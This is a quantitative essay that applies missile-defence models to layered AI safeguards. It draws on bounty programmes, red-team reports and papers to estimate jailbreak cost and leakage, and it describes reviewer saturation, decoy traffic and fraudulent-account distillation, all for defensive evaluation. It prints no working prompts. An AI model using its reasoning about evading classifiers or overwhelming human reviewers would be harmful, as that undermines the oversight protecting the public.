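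Wi-Fi routers once had a weakness of this kind. Many came with an eight-digit PIN for connecting new devices, which should have allowed 100 million combinations. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) reported that an attacker could tell when the first half of the PIN was correct. The first half had 10,000 possibilities and the second only 1,000, because its last digit was a checksum calculated from the others. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, put the number of attempts needed at 11,000. Many routers also had no proper lockout after repeated failures.

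The lock is an extreme model of an AI stack because an attacker can turn each dial without moving the others. In a real stack, changing a prompt to get it past one layer may cause another layer to block it, so an attacker would probably need more than 300 attempts, though perhaps far fewer than a million. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* reports tests on assembled pipelines that confirm the danger.

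Refusals should not reveal which component blocked a request. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* recommends this and notes that some current systems do reveal it. A standard refusal message is easy to write, but refusals also have to look alike in other ways. For example, a user who can tell that the system has switched to a weaker model can infer that a classifier intervened. Uninformative refusals also make it harder for honest users to work out why a harmless question was blocked.

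Attackers learn that an attempt failed even if every refusal is identical. Missile defenders who check the result before firing again only save interceptors, but attackers can gain much more from checking because they can use the result to design a better attempt.

### One success, many leaks

Each warhead has to get past the defences separately, but an attacker who can reuse a universal jailbreak has to search for it only once, which can save a lot of effort.

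Anthropic expects that building a biological or chemical weapon would take dozens of harmful answers, so suppose an attacker needs 30. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful answer and a successful method can't be reused, the attacker needs 30,000 attempts on average. If instead each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a jailbreak that then works 75% of the time, finding it takes 1,000 attempts on average and getting the 30 answers takes about 40 more. If such a jailbreak were ten times harder to find, the total would still be only about 10,000 attempts, a third of the number needed without reuse.

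The argument that one leaked answer does little harm therefore holds only for isolated leaks. A developer needs to know whether a leak came from luck or from a method, and can't tell from the leak rate alone.

The risk grows when attackers share or sell jailbreaks, because N is then the number of attempts by all attackers together. If 1,000 people each make one attempt, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed.

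Attackers can also reuse a successful attack on other companies' systems. NIST, the US standards agency, quotes its scientist Apostol Vassilev as saying that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, it is usually not long before someone exploits it in another with the same weakness.

With reuse, the most effective prompt matters more than the average one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the highest leak rate among n prompts the "worst-query risk". They tried to forecast it for Claude models using prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, which another version of Claude had written. For each prompt they calculated a score from its leak rate p:

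ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share scoring above a given ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

With an error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 5% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. Such a forecast is still useful to a developer, because the worst prompt among 900 might seem harmless even if the worst among 90,000 works regularly. Most of the tests measured the probability of particular harmful text, not how useful an answer would be. The prompts also came from a fixed source that did not change in response to refusals, so the forecasts don't cover an attacker who adapts.

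### Is success inevitable?

According to the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who keeps retrying is certain to succeed eventually if the leak rate is above zero. Two recent proofs bear on whether a defence can avoid gaps entirely.

The first concerns filters that are weaker than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but opening it takes a set amount of computation that nobody can shortcut. A model with enough time to open the puzzle can therefore read a harmful instruction inside it, while a filter that runs for much less time cannot.

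Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, some language models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than they do. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they can construct a model and a source of harmful prompts that such a filter cannot tell from the innocent ones. A filter as powerful as the model would avoid this problem, but it would remove much of the reason for having a separate filter, because it would need as much computation as the model and developers would have to make it safe too.

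Ball and colleagues prove that output filters, which check a model's answers, can also fail when harm is very hard to judge, even if they have more computing power than the model. They give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. This limit matters less when experts can readily recognise a harmful answer.

The theorem about prompt filters establishes that some models cannot be protected by such filters, although Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the work as applying to every system that relies on filters. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum through a flaw that experts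 had considered theoretical.

The theorem also covers only filters without access to the model's internals. Refusal training changes the model itself, and an activation probe uses the results of the model's computation, so the theorem covers neither. This is a reason to include such layers in a stack, but it does not show that they are safe.

Vassilev published the second proof in a security journal in May 2026. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), an earlier version, sets out the argument. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. Vassilev treats a system's guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a large number.

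The proof works by contradiction:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true for some prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it.
3. That program needs to contain the number n only once, and the rest of it stays the same whatever n is. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n.
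4. A program shorter than n would then output x, which contradicts the statement. The checker can never verify it.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any set of guardrails, and gives a second version of the theorem for systems that accept prompts of limited length. This conclusion needs a further step, because the statement the checker cannot verify concerns program length, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. The theorem would apply equally to a filter that refused every prompt, which would be useless but impossible to evade. The claim that no fixed set of guardrails will stop every jailbreak is very plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the long record of jailbreaks.

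Even if every stack has a gap, finding it could be easy or practically impossible. A lock with a random 128-bit key can be opened, for example, but trying every key at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a prompt. Ball and colleagues show that harmful prompts can take little computation to construct, but only for the models in their theorems, so their result doesn't establish how much work it would take to attack a particular commercial system.

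Cryptographers can usually estimate how much work the best known attack on a key would take. Nobody has a comparable estimate for layered AI safeguards, because the share of attacks that get through depends on the wording, the request and what the attacker has learned. Developers have to measure the work by paying people to attack the system, and the result can change when someone thinks of a new method.

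According to NIST, Vassilev wants developers to search constantly for new jailbreaks and update their guardrails until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". If each attempt costs ten cents and attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is ten cents divided by the leak rate, p. At a leak rate of one in a thousand, that is $100. At one in ten million, it is $1 million, more than most people could afford, although an attack could still get through.

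## What do decoys and saturation correspond to in AI safeguards?

The calculations so far have covered the threats but mostly left out the harmless objects around them. These objects matter because a defender who can't tell them from threats has to deal with both.

### Counting apparent warheads

Wilkening treats recognition as a test with a threshold. Sensors measure some property of each object, such as its warmth or how strongly it reflects radar, and the defence treats anything above the threshold as a warhead. If an attack contains W warheads and D decoys, the number of apparent warheads is

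W* = P(warhead called warhead) × W + P(decoy called warhead) × D

The defence has to fire at all W* of them. A warhead can leak either because it falls below the threshold and nobody fires at it, or because the defence recognises it but it survives the interceptors.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Suppose 10 warheads arrive with 20 decoys, and the defenders fire four interceptors at each object that scores above the threshold. The scores for each kind of object follow a bell curve, and the average warhead scores two standard deviations above the average decoy. The table gives the threshold in standard deviations above the average decoy.

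| Threshold | Warheads recognised | Decoys taken for warheads | Apparent warheads | Interceptors | Chance of recognising all ten warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (strict) | 50% | 2% | 5.5 | 22 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 11.6 | 46 | 18% |
| 0 | 97.7% | 50% | 19.8 | 79 | 79% |
| −1 (loose) | 99.9% | 84% | 26.8 | 107 | 99% |

The strict test saves interceptors but almost always lets at least one warhead through without firing at it. Even at a threshold of 0, the chance of stopping all ten warheads would be just under 80% even if no interceptor missed. A defender who wants an 80% chance has to use a looser test and fire at most of the decoys. Better sensors would help more than any choice of threshold. If the two averages were four standard deviations apart, a threshold of 1 would recognise 99.9% of warheads and mistake only 16% of decoys for warheads, and the defence would use about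 53 interceptors.

Against perfect decoys, no threshold helps. Two for each warhead triple the number of interceptors needed, from 40 to 120 at four for each target. A defence with only 100 interceptors then has to perform as well as one with 33 would against the warheads alone. Wilkening chose two decoys because Britain apparently gave each Polaris warhead two sophisticated ones in the 1980s to get past Moscow's defences. (His conclusion says that 100 interceptors, with four for each target, could handle ten warheads with 2.5 decoys each. By his own formula the limit is 25 targets, or 1.5 decoys each.)

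Decoys also reduce the benefit of looking before firing again. A decoy that survives the first round still resembles a warhead, so the defender fires a second round at it. In the ten-warhead example, looking first cuts the average number of interceptors from 40 to 19. With 20 perfect decoys added, which interceptors hit only a third as often as warheads, it cuts the average from 120 to about 85.

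### When the defence can't grow

Gremann (1963), in *A Combinatorial Model for Determining Penetration Probability of Warheads Accompanied by Decoys*, took the attacker's side and asked how many decoys it would take to swamp a fixed number of interceptors. If one warhead arrives with d perfect decoys, and the defence has c interceptors but at least c objects to fire at, then

chance of getting through = 1 − k × c / (d + 1)

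The fraction c / (d + 1) is the chance that the defenders fire at the warhead. Against six interceptors with a k of 0.75, a lone warhead needs 44 decoys for a 90% chance of getting through. With two warheads, 11 decoys give roughly the same chance that at least one gets through, so the second warhead replaces 33 decoys. With three warheads, six decoys are enough.

Gremann assumed that defenders see the whole attack before they fire and can spread their interceptors evenly. He thought staggering the attack would make their job harder, because they would have to ration interceptors without knowing how many objects were still to come. People who review suspicious AI conversations always have to ration their reviews without knowing how many more conversations will come.

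### What volume costs

A defence can avoid decoys by hitting a missile while its engine is still burning, before it can release any. This requires interceptors in orbit, close to the launch site. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a national missile defence with such a layer would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The space-based interceptors account for about 60% of the cost.

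TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes figures for the layer, which would need 7,800 interceptors, at an average of $22 million each, to engage ten missiles launched together. An eleventh missile in the same launch would exceed its capacity. The interceptors would have three to five minutes to reach a missile, and most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. If two are fired at each missile, 20 must be within reach, which means keeping 390 in orbit for each one that can fire. Each lasts about five years, so the layer would need roughly 30,000 satellites over 20 years. Its full cost is $743 billion, or $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once.

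These figures are for a design the CBO drew up itself, because the Pentagon has not published its plans for Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump announced in 2025. The programme's manager rejects the estimate and says the system will stay within $185 billion (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). The CBO told senators that the programme had first briefed it only five days before their September hearing.

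An automatic AI classifier runs wherever a request arrives, so it has no equivalent of the 389 out-of-reach interceptors. Human review is more like missile defence, because a company has to employ enough reviewers for a busy day and each reviewer can examine only one conversation at a time.

### Honest questions as decoys

A missile attacker has to build and launch decoys, but most of the decoys that AI safeguards face are requests from honest users, such as virologists asking about their experiments and security engineers testing their own systems. These requests arrive every day, whether or not anyone is attacking. Wilkening's equation still applies, but D, the number of decoys, is very large.

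Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are real attacks. Its safeguards flag 0.05% of conversations, the same share that the production system of Cunningham and colleagues refused. That makes 5,000 flags a day. Even if the safeguards catch every attack, the equation gives

5,000 = 1 × 100 + 0.00049 × 9,999,900

At most 2% of flagged conversations are attacks. The safeguards wrongly flag fewer than one harmless conversation in 2,000, but harmless conversations outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to one, so the safeguards flag at least 49 harmless conversations for each attack they catch. For half of the flagged conversations to be attacks, the safeguards would have to catch every attack and wrongly flag only one harmless conversation in 100,000.

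The share of attacks in all traffic, called the base rate, is a guess here. With 1,000 attacks a day, up to 20% of the flags would be for real attacks, and with ten a day, at most 0.2% would be. A developer can't measure the base rate directly, because attacks that no safeguard flags go uncounted.

### What this asks of reviewers

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged conversation and can review for six hours a day. The table shows how many reviewers the service would need on duty if people examined every flag.

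| Share of conversations flagged | Flags a day | Largest possible share that are attacks | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 500 | 20% | 14 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 2% | 139 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 0.2% | 1,389 |
| 5.5% | 550,000 | 0.02% | 15,278 |

The last row matches the share of conversations that the first stage escalates in Cunningham and colleagues' final system. No company could have people read that many conversations, so a second classifier has to handle them. The first row requires all 100 attacks to be among the 500 most suspicious conversations, but attacks by someone who is good at sounding harmless won't rank that high.

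At 5,000 flags a day, a reviewer would read 36 conversations and find a real attack on fewer than three days in four. A reviewer who marked every conversation harmless would be right 98% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a reviewer would recognise an attack. Adding known attacks to the queue would be a better test.

Even careful reviewers would act against many honest users. If they recognised 95% of the attacks and mistook 5% of the harmless conversations for attacks, they would act against 95 attackers and 245 honest users each day. That is much better than acting on the flags alone, but 72% of the people affected would be innocent.

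Counting flags for each account should help, because attackers who need dozens of answers will usually be flagged more than once. If 0.05% of harmless conversations are flagged at random, an honest user who has 300 conversations in a month has about a 14% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of three or more.

But some users are falsely flagged more often than others. A virologist who asks about viruses every day may be flagged just as often, so a high flag count can't distinguish the virologist from a patient attacker. Vetting such users in advance, as OpenAI does for some life-sciences organisations, removes these decoys, which better counting can't do.

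Persistence works against an attacker who stays on one account. In Gremann's model, extra warheads help the attacker because only one has to get through. With account review, however, one recognised conversation can be enough to lose the account. If reviewers have time for only a tenth of the flags and recognise three-quarters of the attacks they read, an attacker has a 7.5% chance of being caught with one flagged conversation and about a 90% chance with 30 on the same account. An overworked review team can therefore still catch someone who needs 30 answers, provided that the classifiers flag the conversations and the attacker doesn't spread them over 30 accounts.

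### Hiding among harmless requests

Some attackers spread their requests over many accounts and add harmless traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude to AI labs in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The labs collect Claude's answers to train their own models, which is called distillation. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

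This was camouflage rather than saturation. The unrelated requests were useful because they looked ordinary, so they would have added little to a queue of suspicious conversations. The case doesn't show anyone trying to overwhelm reviewers.

A network of that size could probably do so, at least for a while. If each of 20,000 accounts raised one flag every four days, they would add 5,000 flags a day and double the queue in the example. With the same number of reviewers, each flag would be half as likely to be read. But every decoy that raises a flag also draws attention to the account that sent it, and thousands of similar conversations would be easier to recognise as a group than one at a time. An attacker may do better to rely on the false flags that honest users already produce.

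### When the gate takes a threat for a decoy

A filter can also misclassify a threat as a decoy, as the risk gate did in the first design of *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. The gate was meant to spare harmless requests the side effects of the defence, but it also let 116 of 300 harmful requests through unprotected, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

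By these figures, a request the gate cleared was about 4.3 times as likely to succeed as one it flagged. The missing protection explains only part of the difference. The paper does not specify whether the 73% refers to Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, but we can work out what each case would imply from the overall success rates.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with no defence, all 300 requests | 34.0% | 21.7% |
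| Success rate with the gated defence, all 300 requests | 26.3% | 14.7% |
| Implied success rate for the 116 cleared requests | about 50% | about 28% |
| Implied success rate for the 184 flagged requests | about 11% | about 7% |

The requests the gate cleared had no defence, yet on either model they succeeded more often than undefended requests did on average. The gate therefore tended to miss the requests that the main model was more likely to answer. This is another case of correlated failure between layers, and it let more requests succeed than if the gate had missed 116 at random.

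A gate also limits the defences behind it, as P(track) limits interceptors in Wilkening's model. Even if the defence behind this gate had stopped every request it received, the 116 requests the gate cleared would still have leaked, and the overall attack success rate would have been about 19% on Qwen or 11% on Llama. The researchers' final design, which protects every request and checks every answer, reached 9.7% and 4.0%, even though no part of it was perfect.

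The final design removed the gate, but it also replaced one of the prompt protections and added the check on answers. A closer comparison is with one of the gated design's own prompt protections, which marks the user's text as data rather than instructions. Applied alone to every request, it allowed 20.3% of attacks on Qwen and 7.0% on Llama. The gated design combined it with another protection and still allowed a larger share on both models.

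A first stage that uses little compute can work if its threshold is loose enough. When Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system, they set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. They could tolerate the extra false alarms because users don't notice when an exchange is escalated to the second stage.

### What an attacker can saturate

An automatic classifier that runs on every request is hard to saturate because its workload grows only as fast as the use of the main model. Someone who sends twice as many requests must pay for twice as many answers, and the developer can limit how many requests each account sends.

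A more expensive second stage has less spare capacity, since the developer builds it for a fraction of the traffic. In an early version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, the second classifier cost about three times as much to run as the first and received roughly 10% of the traffic. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, an attacker would have to pay for a million extra conversations a day, all reaching the second stage, to double its work. The total screening bill would rise by only about 31%, because the first stage accounts for most of it.

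A sudden surge could still exceed the second stage's capacity for a time. The developer then has to choose between releasing the waiting answers unchecked, which would let harmful ones through, and holding them back, which would protect against attackers but delay or refuse honest users. When the risk is biological weapons, holding them back seems clearly better.

Human review is much easier to saturate. Twice as many flags require twice as many trained reviewers, and a company can't hire them quickly. Reviewers who fall behind can read the most suspicious conversations first, which is better than choosing at random but favours attackers whose conversations score just above the threshold for flagging.

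Users' patience is also limited. Every added layer or looser threshold for blocking stops more harmless requests, and these tend to come from the same people, whose work resembles an attack. The seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed put around Vicuna refused 83 of 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Few biologists would keep using a system that refused their questions that often, and a developer that lost them would be under pressure to relax its safeguards.

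The layered defence on Qwen illustrates how the price rises. In this test an attacker had ten attempts at each request.

| Defence on Qwen | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused | Fall in attack success per extra point of false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 9.6% | – |
| Safety reminder | 60.3% | 10.8% | 11.7 points |
| Marking the user's text as data | 56.7% | 12.4% | 6.3 points |
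| Full layered defence | 45.0% | 19.6% | 2.9 points |

Moving from the third defence to the fourth reduced attack success by only about 1.6 points for each additional point of false refusals. The prompt protections caused most of the false refusals. The check on answers gave most of the improvement against the fixed set of attacks, but caused only 16 of the full defence's 49 false refusals on Qwen and four of 64 on Llama. The researchers therefore suggest that a configuration with fewer false refusals is possible. A developer who needs to limit false refusals would benefit from measuring how many each layer causes before deciding which layers to keep.

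## How hard are deployed safeguards to break, and what does a break yield?

Most of the leak rates in the calculations so far were illustrative or came from small open models. Since late 2025, several organisations have measured the safeguards on commercial models. Anthropic counts the attempts testers need to break them, the UK AI Security Institute counts the hours of expert work, and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures the cost in dollars. Their figures give very different impressions of how secure these models are, mainly because each organisation assumes a different attacker.

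### One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues tested four generations of Anthropic's classifiers by offering outsiders money to break them. Each tester looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. AI graders scored each answer against a checklist and counted it as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. A method that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

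In December 2025, Anthropic ran the newest system, the two-stage one that starts with a probe, on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated 5.5% of queries, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal, fewer than one in 100 of those escalated. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no method that worked on all eight questions.

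The table compares this system with its predecessors. The 95% intervals follow from the paper's counts if each discovery is an independent random event.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
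| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

By these rates the newest system is almost four times as hard to break as the oldest, but one discovery is very little evidence. The interval is so wide because a count of one is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6. The interval's upper end is worse than the oldest system's measured rate. Testers would have found no more than one vulnerability about 48% of the time if the newest system were as easy to break as the one before it, and about 12% of the time if it were as easy to break as the oldest.

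There is better evidence that the three newer systems, which all judge the question and answer together, are stronger as a group than the oldest. Testers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the newer systems. That is less than half the oldest system's rate, and chance alone would produce so large a gap about one time in 20. Anthropic's newest system also uses an eighth as much computing as the one before it. That saving came without clearly weakening the safeguards, but the counts can't establish that the version using the least computing is also the strongest.

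The tests changed between rounds too. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions and checklists, and shifted the rewards towards methods that work on every question. These changes probably made the testers more effective, in which case the table understates the progress. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5.

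Bounty results only reflect the attempts of people who take part. On the oldest system, testers found four methods that got it to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one on the second system, after 100 hours, and none on the third. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. As with the third system, bounty testers found no such jailbreak on the newest one.

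During development and testing, the researchers found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are. In Wilkening's model, such bugs would count as failures of shared equipment.

### Hours of expert time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI poses as an attacker in these tests, in partnership with the developers. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

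Deployed safeguards have become harder to break. AISI compares two tests on biological misuse, using models released six months apart. Breaking the earlier model's safeguards took an expert ten minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked, while the later model's took more than seven hours, because the team had to develop a new jailbreak. The often-quoted 40-fold improvement comes from this comparison.

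That ratio comes from a single search time for each model. If search times varied as widely as the waits between random events, the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. Experts' search times probably vary less than that, and a rise from minutes to hours fits the other evidence, but the figure of 40 is imprecise.

Biological misuse is the best-defended subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) mentions a model that took the team about five hours to break for biological misuse and only ten minutes for other kinds of harm. For the latest models from different developers, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", but these gaps are large. AISI attributes them to how much each developer invests in safeguards. More capable models are not much harder to break, and in data from a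 public competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

Five or seven hours is far less than the 1,736 hours that Anthropic's bounty testers spent on one partial success. AISI doesn't name the models, so the safeguards may differ. The attackers certainly differ, as AISI's team has been attacking leading models for two years. Automation also helps attackers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, report that one automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed classifier on 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on which of three Claude models the classifier protected. The test covered only the classifier, not account monitoring, and would count a request as getting past even if the main model then refused it.

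### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tried to estimate how much effort it takes to find a working attack. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's answers.

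The researchers had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains. Running every attack on all of them would have been too expensive, so they discarded weak attacks early. Within a domain, an attack had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. They tested these four models in July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
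|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expert guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini. Expert-guided and random attacks did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones. The true counts may be higher, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked.

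The $58 is FAR.AI's total spending on Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an even lower figure of $24 for cyberattacks alone. These averages don't quite describe an attacker, who needs only one jailbreak but has to confirm that it is reliable. Many of the 63 may also be versions of one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, roughly

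cost = price per attempt × attacks tried × attempts per attack × redundancy factor

The redundancy factor depends on how similar the successful attacks are. For two attacks, similarity is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. If ten equally good attacks all have the same similarity r to one another, they count as

10 / (1 + 9r)

distinct attacks. Suppose each attack combines three techniques and every pair shares two of them. Each pair then uses four techniques in all, so r is 2/4, or 0.5. The ten attacks count as about 1.8, and the estimated cost of finding one rises by a factor of 5.5. The mathematics is much the same as for layers that fail together, except that here the correlation hurts the attacker.

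This correction is debatable. Someone who draws attacks at random from FAR.AI's own collection will find a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones are alike. The similarity matters for an attacker with a different collection, which might lack the technique that all the working attacks depend on. By this second method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average but its most expensive by this method, excluding biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak. The ranking of the models stays the same.

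### A lower bound when nothing works

FAR.AI could estimate only a minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If three in every 1,000 random attacks worked, 1,000 attacks would all fail just 5% of the time, so 1,000 failures give 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 work. Timm and colleagues calculated that, at the corresponding success rate, a universal jailbreak would cost $14,200 to find in each domain.

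The bound depends on how much testing FAR.AI did as well as on how strong the safeguards are. Ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it to about $142,000, with no change to the models. It bounds the average cost, although the researchers describe it as the least an attacker will have to spend. If the average were $14,200, an attacker would still have about a one-in-ten chance of succeeding for less than $1,500. The bound applies only to people searching at random with FAR.AI's static attacks.

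The same tests give some evidence about which layers prevent harmful answers. Timm and colleagues sent all 360 requests to each model ten times without any jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave one for a single request, and Grok 4.5 did for 15. The next table gives the share of these plain requests that the developer's systems blocked before the main model generated anything. "Broken" marks the domains where random search found a universal jailbreak.

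| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1%, broken | 99% | 0%, broken | 0%, broken | 0%, broken |
| Grok 4.5 | 39%, broken | 82% | 6%, broken | 0%, broken | 0%, broken |

Random search found nothing in the nine cases where this early check blocked more than 80% of plain requests, but it found a universal jailbreak in eight of the other 11. All four developers have a strong early check for biology, and the biology safeguards held on all four models. These results fit the argument for adding a separate filter to refusal training, but they don't prove it, because a developer that builds a good filter for a subject probably also trains its model harder to refuse requests about it. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards also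 held in three domains where the early check blocked few requests, so some other layer must have stopped the attacks there.

### Experts against the same models

Static attacks can make a model seem safer than it is. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks also produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed one in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert time costs $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for the models it couldn't break.

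The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, so FAR.AI may have attacked a stronger system. But the next model followed a similar pattern. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 says AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated those attacks before release. AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods.

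A developer that passes FAR.AI's test therefore learns little about how its stack would fare against a skilled, adaptive attacker. Failing is more informative, because it means people with public techniques and a few hundred dollars can get through. FAR.AI also presents the standard as a minimum.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures the chance of getting harmful help from newer models in a single attempt, using attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. In November 2026 this chance was 2.9% for biological weapons and 1.4% for chemical weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra, and 6.2% and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the formula for repeated attempts would give an attacker an even chance of getting past Astra's biology safeguards at least once in about 24 tries. These are rates for single answers, so they don't show whether either model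 has a universal jailbreak or how hard one would be to find.

The competitions also suggest that success depends heavily on the attacker. Across 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, about 1,260 each on average, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If everyone were equally skilled, almost anyone who made a few hundred attempts would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others may have given up early, but the average success rate across all the testers is still a poor guide to what the best of them can do.

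### Eight questions and one method

Anthropic's eight-question test is designed to distinguish a universal jailbreak from a run of luck. If an attacker has a 50% chance on each question and the results are independent, the chance of getting all eight answers is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. If instead half of all methods work on every question and the other half work on none, the chance on any one question is still 50%, but so is the chance of getting all eight, because the successes are perfectly correlated. A method that gets all eight answers is therefore much more likely to be universal than lucky.

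The standard for a high-risk vulnerability leaves more room for luck, since an attacker with an independent 50% chance on each of eight questions would get six or more answers 14% of the time. With ten tries at each question, the same attacker would get all eight answers 99% of the time without having found a general method. The test can distinguish a general method from luck only if it holds the method fixed and limits retries.

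A very useful jailbreak can also fail the test. A method needs about a 92% chance on each question to have an even chance of getting all eight. One that works on 75% of requests, which is enough for FAR.AI to count it as universal, would pass only 10% of the time. Anthropic's report that nobody answered all eight questions on its newest system therefore doesn't rule out a method like this. The one high-risk vulnerability that testers found may have been of this kind.

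### How good are the answers?

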